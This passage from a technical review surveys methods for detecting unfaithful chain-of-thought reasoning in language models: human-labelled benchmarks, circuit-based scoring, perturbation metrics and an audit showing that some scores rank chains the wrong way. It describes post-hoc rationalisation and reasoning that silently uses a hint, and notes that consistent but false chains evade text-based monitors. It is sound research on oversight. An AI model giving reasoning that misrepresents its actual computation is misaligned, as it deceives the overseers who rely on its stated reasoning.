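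In a third example, the model goes through four options for which ethnic group loves dancing and picks a wrong one. The annotators explained the label by saying that the chain "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". This is a guess about when the model settled on its answer. It can't be confirmed from the text, but an answer-probability curve might show it.

Shen and colleagues defend their approach on two grounds. First, nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, but earlier work suggests that unfaithful reasoning often leaves visible traces, which are a practical substitute. Second, the two annotators agreed closely, with a kappa between 81.0 and 97.2 depending on the domain.

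The first argument is reasonable in some cases, since a chain that contradicts itself just before the answer probably isn't a full account of how the model got there. But annotators can't tell from the text when a chain is fluent and consistent but false, which is the case where a developer most needs help. Faithful chains can also look unfaithful, because a model that reasons badly may describe its process accurately in a chain with skipped steps and weak arguments. Annotators are instructed to accept honest mistakes as faithful, but they often can't tell from the text whether a missing step was also missing from the computation.

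The second argument shows that the labels are consistent, not that they are right. Two people can agree about how a chain reads and both be wrong about what the model did, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings. The agreement figures also describe the labels after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't resolve, so agreement between two people working independently would probably be lower.

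Text-based labels also favour detectors that read text. The judging prompt in the paper's appendix has the same three answer codes as the annotators' instructions and much the same definitions of unfaithful reasoning. A language model that follows the prompt does nearly the same task as the annotators, with the same information. Its high score shows that it can imitate them, but is only indirect evidence that it can detect unfaithful reasoning.

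A model might settle on an answer immediately, then write a flawless derivation that played no part in choosing it. The annotators would label this chain faithful. A probability measure that correctly detected the early answer would flag the chain as unfaithful, and the benchmark would count the flag as a false alarm. If there are many such chains, an accurate measure could score poorly.

This could explain a modest score, but it is less convincing as an explanation for answer tracing's actual scores. The annotators classified 42% of the unfaithful chains as post-hoc reasoning, the kind that answer tracing should catch. If the labels and the probability curve both tracked post-hoc reasoning even roughly, they should agree slightly more often than they would by chance. They didn't, so at least one of them isn't measuring what its designers intended, and we can't tell which from the benchmark.

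Shen and colleagues accept that this is unresolved. They plan to check whether the visible signs match the model's actual decision process, using tools such as causal probing and inspection of hidden states. Barez and colleagues call more generally for the same kind of evidence, from causal tests such as activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another run to see whether the output changes.

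### How well the judges hold up

The judges' lead also depends partly on which model wrote the reasoning. On TruthfulQA, Faithful-Judge's F1 is 76.1 for Qwen, but 52.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 50.9 for Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write misleading chains that are harder to detect.

Some of this drop may occur because the stronger models produced fewer unfaithful chains, and F1 tends to fall when positive cases are rarer. On LogiQA, Faithful-Judge's F1 is lower for GPT-4o-mini (71.2) than for Llama (77.7), but its kappa is higher (58.8 compared with 45.6). On AQuA, however, kappa falls from about 65 for the open models to about 45 for the closed ones. So the evidence that stronger models are harder to judge is mixed.

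### Comparing the text with the model's circuits

In May 2026, much of the same team tried to add the internal evidence that the benchmark lacked. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CIE-Scorer, which compares a chain of thought with an approximate map of the computation behind it.

Such a map is called a circuit. To build one, the researchers replace parts of the network with a stand-in made of simpler units, called features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. The contribution of feature s to target t is

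A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is how active the feature is and w is the strength of its influence on the target.

Doing this for every token in a long chain takes too much memory, so CIE-Scorer first chooses a few tokens in each sentence. This is the only place where it uses token entropy:

1. It discards the tokens in the sentence with the lowest entropy, where the model had little doubt about what to write.
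2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions change. The result is a necessity score, N.
3. It combines N with the token's entropy H, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, and keeps the tokens with the highest importance, I = N(1 + βH).

The researchers set β to 0.5, so entropy can raise a token's importance by at most half. A token with N = 0.8 and H = 0.2 gets 0.88, while one with N = 0.2 and the maximum entropy gets 0.30. A token that changes nothing when replaced gets zero, however uncertain the model was. The researchers' reason is that uncertainty doesn't imply causal importance. For example, a model may be unsure which connecting word to use even though the choice doesn't affect its answer.

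CIE-Scorer then builds two graphs with one node per sentence. The first uses the circuits, and the second uses the model's hidden states as it processes the written sentences. The final score, s, is a distance between the graphs that accounts for both the content of the sentences and the links between them. A large distance is meant to indicate that the written reasoning does not match the model's computation.

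### Gains and costs of CIE-Scorer

The researchers tested CIE-Scorer on Llama's chains from FaithCoT-Bench. Its F1 was 1.4 to 4.2 points higher than that of every other method they listed, but they left out Faithful-Judge, the benchmark's best detector overall. The next table includes it, using the original scores.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer accuracy | CIE-Scorer F1 | Faithful-Judge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
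| LogiQA | 69.0 | 60.8 | 77.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| AQuA | 77.0 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0 | 79.7 | 79.2 |

CIE-Scorer is slightly ahead on three sets and far behind on LogiQA. The claim that it has the best accuracy on every set doesn't hold either. The comparison lists an accuracy of 71.6 for the "adding mistakes" method on AQuA, but the original benchmark lists 81.6, which is higher than CIE-Scorer's 77.0. The original number is probably correct because it is consistent with the F1 and kappa published alongside it.

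On HLE-Bio, CIE-Scorer scores 79.7, which is 3.5 points higher than answer tracing's inflated 76.2. Answer tracing's score comes from 28 chains, and flagging all of them would give 83.3, more than CIE-Scorer's score. However, the researchers may have tested CIE-Scorer on a different selection of chains.

Entropy alone was a poor way to choose which tokens to trace. When the researchers used only entropy, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points and F1 by 13. Using only the necessity score led to smaller drops, about 6.5 points in accuracy and 9 in F1. Combining the two worked best, so entropy seems to help as a filter.

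CIE-Scorer used about half the peak memory of CRV, an earlier detector that traces circuits at every token, and traced about two-thirds fewer tokens. CRV ran out of memory on LogiQA and HLE-Bio on an 80 GB graphics processor. On the other two sets, CIE-Scorer cut the running time by 68% and 47%. But it is still far more demanding than reading off probabilities, because it needs the model's weights, a set of stand-in features trained for that particular model, and labelled chains to train on.

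The labelled chains are the main problem. For a chain with label y, where 1 means unfaithful, the training minimises

L = (1 − y)·s + y·max(0, m − s)

Training pulls the two graphs together when the annotators called a chain faithful, and pushes them at least a distance m apart when they called it unfaithful. Because training produces the larger distance for unfaithful chains, that distance can't confirm that the labels match the model's computation. The detector may have learned only which internal features go with text that looks unfaithful to a reader.

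The researchers did find one pattern that training on the yes-or-no labels would not directly produce. Chains labelled post-hoc differed from their circuits mainly in content (correlation 0.58, versus 0.22 for structure), while broken chains differed mainly in structure (0.61, versus 0.24 for content). This fits the definitions of the two categories, but the same annotators assigned the categories from the same text, and a chain with missing steps might produce an unusual graph whether or not it was faithful. A stronger test would measure the distance without training on the labels, then check it on chains where researchers know from another source what the model computed.

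## 2025 to May 2026: tests where the true computation is known

If nobody knows what a model computed, a faithfulness score can only be compared with other estimates of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared its measures with LLM judges' verdicts, and FaithCoT-Bench compared detectors with human experts' labels. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) accepts that every existing metric is therefore only a proxy. It also doubts that human judgment can solve the problem, because people have so little insight into how billions of parameters produce an answer. When two proxies disagree, as answer tracing and the experts did, either could be wrong.

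Researchers can independently find out part of a model's computation in two ways. One is to change what the model believes, so that one explanation of its answer is true and another is false. The other is to use tasks where the answer reveals some of the steps that produced it.

### One answer, two possible reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ask a model whether Satchel Paige, an American baseball player, plays baseball professionally. Before the question, they add a "new fact" to the prompt, that Paige plays hurling (an Irish field sport), and tell the model to use it. The model should now answer No.

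Suppose we make a second version of the prompt, in which Paige plays cricket. The model should answer No again, but for a different reason. That gives us two explanations:

- Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball.
- Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport cricket, not baseball.

When the prompt mentions hurling, the hurling explanation should be faithful and the cricket explanation unfaithful. Both explanations have the same structure and support the same answer, so a metric can't distinguish them by whether the answer is right. This avoids a problem with FaithCoT-Bench, where wrong answers and unfaithful chains tended to occur together.

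Adding facts to the prompt is called in-context editing, and it doesn't change the model's weights. The researchers also tried MEMIT, a method that changes the weights where a fact seems to be stored. They mostly used in-context editing because MEMIT needs careful tuning and only handles facts with a simple subject, relation and object.

They also wrote the explanations themselves, or had another model write them, because an edited model doesn't always mention the edited fact.

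### Diagnosticity

To score a metric, the researchers count how often it prefers the faithful explanation. They call this causal diagnosticity, after a measure that Chan, Kong and Liang introduced in 2022 for methods that rate the importance of each input word. For N pairs of explanations,

D = (1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is 1 if the metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score, 0 if it gives it the lower score, and 0.5 if the scores are equal. A metric that scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

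This resembles AUROC, but AUROC compares every faithful case with every unfaithful one, while diagnosticity only compares two explanations of the same answer. Here are some invented scores for three questions:

| Question | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For each question, the metric scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, so its diagnosticity is 1. But the unfaithful explanation for question 1 scores higher than the faithful ones for questions 2 and 3. Across all questions, only six of the nine possible pairings of a faithful and an unfaithful explanation are ranked correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.67. Someone with a single chain of thought has no matching alternative to compare it with, which makes detection harder, so a high diagnosticity doesn't guarantee a useful detector.

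### The tasks and the metrics

The Paige question belongs to FactCheck, the simplest of four tasks. In the Analogy task, the model must complete a line such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with the right country. It could rely on both cities being capitals, or just on both being cities in those countries. The researchers change one country's capital, so only the second reason still works.

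In Object Counting, the model might have to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The normal answer is 2. If an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, the answer is still 2, but the fruits are now the countertop and the kiwifruit. The multi-hop task uses 200 questions that take several steps, such as whether the original James Bond actor was born near the Washington Monument. An edit can move Sean Connery's birthplace from Scotland to India without changing the answer.

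Four of the metrics adapt Lanham and colleagues' tests. Each alters the explanation and measures what happens to the probability of the answer. If z is the probability of the model's top answer after the full explanation, and z′ is the probability of the same answer after the alteration, then

score = z − z′

The probabilities cover only the allowed answers, such as yes and no. The alterations are:

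- **Early answering** keeps only the first third of the explanation's characters.
- **Filler tokens** replaces every character with three dots.
- **Adding mistakes** swaps one word for its opposite.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords the explanation. A faithful explanation should survive this, so the score is 1 − (z − z′).

In the Paige example, the probability of No was 0.96 after the full explanation. Early answering cut the explanation to "Satchel Paige profess", and the probability fell to 0.05, giving a score of 0.91.

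This version of early answering uses two points on the answer-probability curve, one a third of the way along and one at the end, so it is the closest method here to answer tracing. The researchers didn't test answer tracing itself or information gain.

The remaining metric, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It is much slower than the others.

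### Which metrics beat chance

The researchers ran the metrics on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each cell below gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then for Gemma.

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.65 |
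| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.48 |

Only the filler tokens metric beat chance by a statistically significant margin on every task with both models. Early answering did well on FactCheck but no better than chance on the multi-hop questions, which most resemble ordinary reasoning. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than chance overall.

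CC-SHAP's accuracy depended heavily on the model. On the Analogy task, it preferred the faithful explanation 94% of the time with Gemma and 32% of the time with Qwen. A developer who tested it only on Gemma would have missed that it usually picked the wrong explanation for Qwen.

The researchers also tested simulatability, a measure of whether an explanation written after the answer helps a smaller model predict that answer. All of its scores were between 0.50 and 0.51.

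### Probabilities compared with yes-or-no scores

Lanham and colleagues recorded only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava compared this yes-or-no version of each metric with the probability version, using Qwen:

| Metric | Version | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| | Probability | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
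| Early answering | Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | Probability | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | Yes or no | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| | Probability | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | Yes or no | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | Probability | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The probability version did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions involve paraphrasing. This is better evidence for using probabilities than Siegel and colleagues had, because only the scoring changes in each comparison.

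However, the design puts the yes-or-no versions at a disadvantage. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, and replacing them with dots makes them almost identical. The answer will therefore usually change in both cases or in neither, which counts as a tie and scores 0.5. The comparison shows that probabilities pick up differences that yes-or-no scores miss, but not that those differences are large enough to be useful.

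The score differences behind a high diagnosticity may well be tiny, since diagnosticity gives full credit for any difference, even 0.9002 against 0.9001. Gemma's answer probabilities changed very little under early answering and filler tokens, yet its diagnosticity was often high. The researchers take this as a sign that some of the metrics may be too sensitive to minor noise. Such small differences would be of little use to a detector that had to classify single chains of thought using a fixed cutoff.

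### Why filler tokens came out ahead

Replacing the reasoning with dots may not be a good test of faithfulness, because the formula implies that the dots may contribute very little.

The researchers also tried a simpler version that replaces the whole explanation with a single ellipsis. Diagnosticity rose in almost every case. For Qwen, it rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on FactCheck and from 0.56 to 0.79 on the Analogy task. They conclude that a more natural alteration makes the metric more robust.

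In this version, the altered text is the same for both explanations. If both also lead to the same top answer, z′ is the same too, and it cancels when we compare the scores:

score(faithful) − score(unfaithful) = z(faithful) − z(unfaithful)

The metric therefore ranks higher whichever explanation leaves the model more confident in its answer, regardless of the result after the dots. This would explain why the choice of symbol hardly mattered. Dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks all gave Qwen exactly 0.948 on FactCheck and 0.786 on the Analogy task.

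The faithful explanation would leave the model more confident because it mentions hurling, the sport Paige plays in the prompt. An explanation that mentions cricket contradicts the prompt, so a metric can do well just by detecting that contradiction, without measuring how the model used either explanation.

The researchers' check on their own edits supports the same conclusion. For each pair, they tested whether the faithful explanation had the lower perplexity, meaning that it was more predictable to the edited model. On FactCheck, it did in nearly 100% of pairs. Low perplexity, if used as a sign of faithfulness, would therefore have a diagnosticity close to 1 on this task, higher than any metric in the main results. Yet in Shen and colleagues' test against human labels, perplexity did about as badly as random flagging.

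The filler tokens metric can still be useful for a single chain, where z′ doesn't cancel and the score measures how much the text raises the probability of the answer. But its high diagnosticity is only weak evidence of how well it measures this.

### The direction of the change

The results also depend on whether the score keeps its sign. Suppose the edited model gives No a probability of 0.90 after the dots, 0.98 after the hurling explanation and 0.70 after the cricket one. The signed scores are +0.08 and −0.20, so the metric correctly ranks the hurling explanation higher. If we ignore the sign, the cricket explanation ranks higher, with 0.20 against 0.08.

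Zaman and Srivastava warn that keeping or dropping the sign has a significant effect. They keep it because an answer that becomes more probable without the explanation shouldn't count as evidence that the explanation is faithful. In an appendix that uses the unsigned change, filler tokens have a diagnosticity of 0.30 on FactCheck with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.83 in the main results. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the example above shows how the sign alone could reverse the ranking.

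In the same appendix, results for Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters did not improve steadily with size. As the models got larger, diagnosticity for paraphrasing rose from 0.74 to 0.94 on Object Counting but fell from 0.71 to 0.40 on the Analogy task.

### Broken sentences and long explanations

When early answering cut the explanation off at "Satchel Paige profess", the probability of No fell to 0.05, even though the prompt still said that Paige plays hurling. Perhaps the model needed the full explanation to use the new fact, and without it relied on what it had learned about Paige in training. In that case, the metric worked as intended. But the drop may also have come from cutting the sentence off mid-word, which would be rare in the training data.

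To reduce this problem, the researchers cut explanations at more natural places, such as the end of a sentence or just before "while" or "since". The gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on three tasks but widened on the Analogy task. The position of the cut therefore affects the score, but awkward cuts don't explain all the disagreement between models.

Length can also distort scores in the original filler-token test, where a 60-character explanation becomes 180 dots and an 80-character one becomes 240. If the model responds to the number of dots, two explanations can get different scores just because one is longer. Using three dots for every explanation removes this difference, which may partly explain why it improved the results.

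The explanations in this test are mostly a sentence or two long, but reasoning models can write thousands of words. Swapping one word for its opposite changes much of a ten-word explanation but almost nothing in a thousand-word one, where later steps can also repeat or correct the altered fact. The score could therefore fall as explanations get longer, even if the model relies on them just as much, and a cutoff chosen on short explanations would then flag too many long ones.

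### How well do we know what the edited model computed?

The test assumes that the model answers because of the edited fact, which is reasonable on FactCheck. Paige did play baseball, so a model that ignored the edit should answer Yes. If it answers No, the edit is the most likely reason.

The other tasks don't have this safeguard. The answer to whether Connery was born near the Washington Monument is No whether his birthplace is Scotland or India. A model that still uses Scotland after the edit will therefore also answer No, and the explanation that mentions India, which the test labels faithful, will be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Object Counting has the same problem, because the answer is 2 with or without the edit. The labels are therefore less certain for the tasks with more complicated reasoning.

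One of the researchers' examples shows another way the labels can fail. The question is whether *The Hunger Games* was P. G. Wodehouse's favorite book. The explanation, that the book came out after Wodehouse died, fits the edited facts. But the model's top answer was yes, with a probability of 0.59, and a reason for answering no can't be a faithful account of why the model answered yes.

The Analogy task had serious problems on the perplexity check, with the supposedly faithful explanation being the more predictable one less than half the time. The researchers suspect that the edits conflict with facts the model has learned very well, such as the capitals of countries. CC-SHAP's 0.94 and 0.32 both come from this task, so it is hard to learn much from them.

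The false explanation also may not always be unfaithful when it comes before the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions hurling, but the model answers No because of the cricket explanation. A metric that detects this dependence would be right, but the test would count it as a mistake. The labels make more sense for explanations written after the answer, which can't have caused it.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the edits, and they ran two more experiments to see how much their choices mattered. When they used MEMIT on Qwen instead of adding facts to the prompt, the scores differed significantly only on FactCheck. MEMIT edits worked better on the Analogy and Object Counting tasks but much worse on FactCheck. When they let the model write its own explanations, the metrics generally did worse, though not significantly. These explanations often didn't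 reflect the edits, so the lower scores may come from incorrect labels.

The experiments give some evidence that the result doesn't come entirely from one editing method. They don't show that an edited model reasons like an ordinary one. When a model has just been given a false fact and told to use it, its answer may depend on its explanation more or less than it normally would.

The framework is also limited to metrics that score an explanation they are given, so it excludes tests that change the question and have the model write a new explanation. The scores it tests don't identify which part of an explanation is false, which the researchers regard as an important limitation of current metrics.

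In their later work on hints, Zaman and Srivastava still recommend metrics that alter the chain, alongside other tools, including causal mediation (separating a hint's direct and indirect effects). These metrics seem reasonable as evidence that an answer depends on the text, but relying on one of them to decide whether a particular chain is faithful would be much riskier.

### Answers that give away the computation

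Sometimes we can learn what a model computed without editing it. For example, in the chain of thought that gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 but its perimeter as 30, the answer alone shows that the model didn't use the 16.

This inference could be wrong, because triangles with sides 5, 12 and 13 are common in textbooks and the model might remember that the perimeter is 30. The answer reveals the computation only if the model has no other plausible way to reach it. Unusual numbers would make the inference safer.

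Labels obtained this way would be based on what the model must have computed, so a chain wouldn't be labeled faithful just because it sounds convincing. The labels also wouldn't depend on false facts planted in the model, so the doubts about edited models wouldn't apply.

Such labels would apply to single chains, without matching pairs, so researchers could report an AUROC instead of a diagnosticity. A metric with an AUROC well above 0.5 can still be a weak detector. Suppose a metric's scores for faithful and unfaithful chains follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.70, a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of faithful chains would catch only about 29% of unfaithful ones.

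A task can reveal a model's intermediate computations only if someone knows in advance which steps could lead to each answer. That is rarely possible when a model is giving advice, planning a project or weighing evidence. A metric could do badly on tasks that meet this condition and better on open-ended reasoning, perhaps because models rely more on written steps when a problem is too long to solve internally. But confirming this would require some other way of finding out what the model computed.

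## 2026: why a step-removal score can point the wrong way

If a model used a step of its reasoning to reach its answer, deleting that step should make the answer less probable. The step-removal score relies on this idea. Take a finished chain of thought C with steps s₁, …, sₙ and final answer a. Delete one step at a time, keep all the others, and average the falls in the answer's probability:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(a | q, C) − p(a | q, C without sᵢ)]

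A high score should mean that the model relied on its written steps, and so that the chain is faithful.

Suppose a model must choose between 30, 32 and 25 in the triangle problem, and writes three steps:

1. 5² + 12² = 169.
2. So the hypotenuse is 13 cm.
3. 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm.

With the full chain, the model gives 30 a probability of 0.96. Here are some invented results for the deletions:

| Deleted step | Probability of 30 | Fall |
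|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Step 2 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Step 3 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

The score is the average fall, 0.11. Deleting step 2 causes only a small fall because step 3 repeats the 13, so a small fall doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted step.

Prefix instability uses early answering instead of deletion. Let Pᵢ be the model's distribution over all the options after the first i steps. The measure is the average change from one distribution to the next:

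V = (1/n) Σᵢ d(Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ)

Here d is a distance between distributions, such as the total variation distance that Siegel and colleagues used. For the same chain, that gives:

| Reasoning so far | 30 | 32 | 25 | Distance from previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | |
| Step 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Steps 1 to 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

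The average is 0.19. This measure is close to answer tracing, except that it counts movement in every direction, including falls and shifts between two losing options. Again, a high value should mean that the reasoning affected the answer.

### Corrupting a step instead of deleting it

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) developed a related score, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They put an error into one step, such as changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". They then cut off everything after that step and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls.

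They measure confidence with logits, which avoids the ceiling that flattens probability curves near 1. The margin m is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among all other tokens. To compare models whose logits have different scales, they divide the margin by S, the typical spread of that model's logits across its vocabulary:

LD = m / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

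A score of 50 means the corruption halved the margin. A negative score means the model became more confident in the correct answer after the corruption.

The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 100 examples per task. Dyck-n requires the model to supply the next closing bracket, PrOntoQA requires simple deductions about made-up creatures, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems.

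| Model | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.0 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.5 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

(The paper's text swaps the PrOntoQA scores of Llama and DeepSeek, but both of its results tables agree on the values above.)

Gemma's −52.5 on PrOntoQA is the most striking result, because the model got 99% of those questions right. Ye and colleagues call this "anti-faithful" behaviour and conclude that Gemma's reasoning there is a post-hoc rationalisation. But the corruption could also produce this result. Their example changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the task asks for True or False. If the correct answer is False, the false "No" might push the model toward that answer. Cutting off the later steps could also raise the model's confidence, regardless of the error's effect.

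They also report a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage on average. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and suggest that developers could cut off the steps after it. But their results vary more than that range suggests. On PrOntoQA, the horizon for Llama and DeepSeek was step 16 of 16, so there were no later steps to cut.

### Can standardising repair a wrong sign?

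S has no effect on NLDD. It divides both margins in the numerator and the one in the denominator, so it cancels:

NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

If corruption reduces the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75 whether S is 2 or 5. Dividing by the clean margin makes the score comparable between models, and it can't change the score's sign because |m_clean| is always positive.

NLDD expresses the damage from corruption as a percentage, which can change how chains rank against each other. A fall from 8 to 5 is larger than a fall from 2 to 0, but the first has an NLDD score of 37.5 and the second has a score of 100. The change in ranking might raise or lower a detector's AUROC. But if corruption hurts faithful chains less than unfaithful ones, using a percentage doesn't address the reason.

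Dividing by the clean margin also produces very large scores when that margin is small. Ye and colleagues exclude a chain only if its standardised margin is below one millionth, so a chain whose margin starts at 0.01 and falls by 1 scores 10,000, and a few such chains can dominate an average.

NLDD's results can't show whether high scores indicate faithful chains, because Ye and colleagues had no independent faithfulness labels. They also kept only chains with correct answers, to separate the quality of the reasoning from failure at the task, but the step-removal score does worst on such chains.

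### An audit of the benchmark's chains

In 2026 another group of researchers audited FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark of reasoning chains labeled by human experts. The public release has 1,303 fully labeled chains. It includes a step-removal score for 633 of them, all from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The file that computes those scores is missing from the release, so the auditors had to take them mostly on trust. They rebuilt the procedure from its description and recomputed 30 scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the stored ones. They call the measure answer tracing, but Shen and colleagues use that name for changes along the answer-probability curve. Prefix instability is therefore the closer match to the method in the benchmark paper.

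The auditors then split the chains by whether the final answer was right. The table gives AUROCs with each measure read as its designers intended:

| Signal | All chains | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Prefix instability | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | | |
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The bottom two rows come from the full labelled set, which covers all four models. On the 633 chains alone, the rule that flags every wrong answer would get about 0.68, based on the published counts.

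Overall, both probability measures tend to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful than faithful ones. If we pick one chain of each kind at random, the step-removal score gets the order wrong about 65% of the time. Even if we reverse the score, it detects unfaithful chains less well than checking whether the answer is wrong. That check needs an answer key, so it isn't a usable detector, but doing worse than it means we haven't shown that the score measures anything beyond correctness.

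The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini with a single fixed prompt, was the only signal based on the model's text or outputs that beat the check. It was not given the correct answers, but its scores also predicted wrong answers (AUROC 0.684), so it may have worked out some of the correct ones.

### What the split by correctness changes

Bentham and colleagues had found a link between accuracy and a related score across whole models and question sets. The audit examines the problem in single chains.

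On right answers, the step-removal score was clearly inverted, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.264 to 0.408. On wrong answers, the interval was 0.402 to 0.538, so the score might have a weak signal in either direction or none. The results for prefix instability were similar.

A large part of the overall inversion comes from comparing right answers with wrong ones. The counts imply that 47% of the pairs used to compute the overall AUROC compare an unfaithful chain that reached a wrong answer with a faithful chain that reached a right one. On those pairs, the step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.300, lower than on right answers alone or wrong answers alone. Chains that reach wrong answers tend to get higher scores, and many of them are unfaithful.

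The score still points the wrong way on right answers after we set this aside. Reversing it there gives an AUROC of 0.667. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of faithful chains would catch about 25% of unfaithful ones. Most of the flags would be false alarms, because only about a fifth of the right-answer chains are unfaithful.

Counting the steps in a chain did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.622, because unfaithful chains with right answers tended to be longer. But length doesn't explain the inversion. When the auditors controlled for it, the AUROC of the reversed step-removal score fell only from 0.667 to 0.643, and that of reversed prefix instability from 0.659 to 0.648.

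The size of the inversion also varies. In the stored scores, the AUROC in the intended direction was 0.43 for one model and 0.29 for the other. On the biomedical questions, with only 40 chains per model, results were near chance. A developer who reversed the score for one model would have little reason to expect the same benefit on another model or subject.

The judge's fall on wrong answers depends on the subject too:

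| Questions | Judge, right answers | Judge, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.905 | 0.880 |
| LogiQA | 0.799 | 0.624 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.724 | 0.604 |
| HLE-Bio | 0.714 | 0.636 |

In algebra, the judge did only slightly worse on wrong-answer chains than on right-answer ones, perhaps because a broken calculation is easy to see. HLE-Bio supplies 29% of the wrong-answer chains but only 1.5% of the right-answer ones, so some of the judge's overall drop in performance comes from harder subject matter. But the judge did worse on wrong-answer chains within every subject.

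### Why the score might be upside down

The auditors' explanation is that the step-removal score measures how much the answer leans on the exact text. A model that can solve a problem will recover its answer when a step goes missing, because it can fill the gap from the question and the remaining steps. A model that can't solve the problem may write an argument for an answer it has already picked, and without part of that argument it loses confidence. In these invented examples, both models end up about equally sure of the right answer:

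| | Full chain | Without step 1 | Without step 2 | Without step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model can solve the problem | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Model argues for a guess | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The first chain may describe exactly how the model solved the problem, but its low score marks it as unfaithful. The second scores higher even though the model chose its answer before writing the chain.

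This explanation fits the results, but it reverses the usual account of post-hoc reasoning, in which the model has already settled on an answer and deleting the text should make no difference. The auditors' explanation requires the model to start with a weaker preference for an answer, which its own text then strengthens. In that case, the text does help produce the final confidence, so it's less clear that the score is wrong. The score may correctly measure the model's reliance on its text, while the annotators object to something else, such as a one-sided argument.

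Differences in question difficulty could also produce the inversion, without any rationalisation. A model might write a tidy chain for an easy question that it could answer without one, and a messy chain for a hard question that it couldn't. If annotators accepted the tidy chains and rejected the messy ones, the score would be lower for the chains they called faithful, even if every chain accurately recorded the model's working.

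### The hint experiment

To check the inversion without human labels, the auditors built a second set of chains from algebra and arithmetic problems. They gave the model each problem without a hint and counted the chain as genuine if the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, they asked again and added "I think the answer is …, but I'm not sure", with the correct answer filled in. They kept the new chain as hint-induced if the model switched to the correct answer and never referred to the hint.

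All the chains in this set therefore end in right answers, which removes correctness as an explanation. On the algebra problems, where the options make the score computable, the step-removal score was inverted again:

| Model | Chains | AUROC as intended | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
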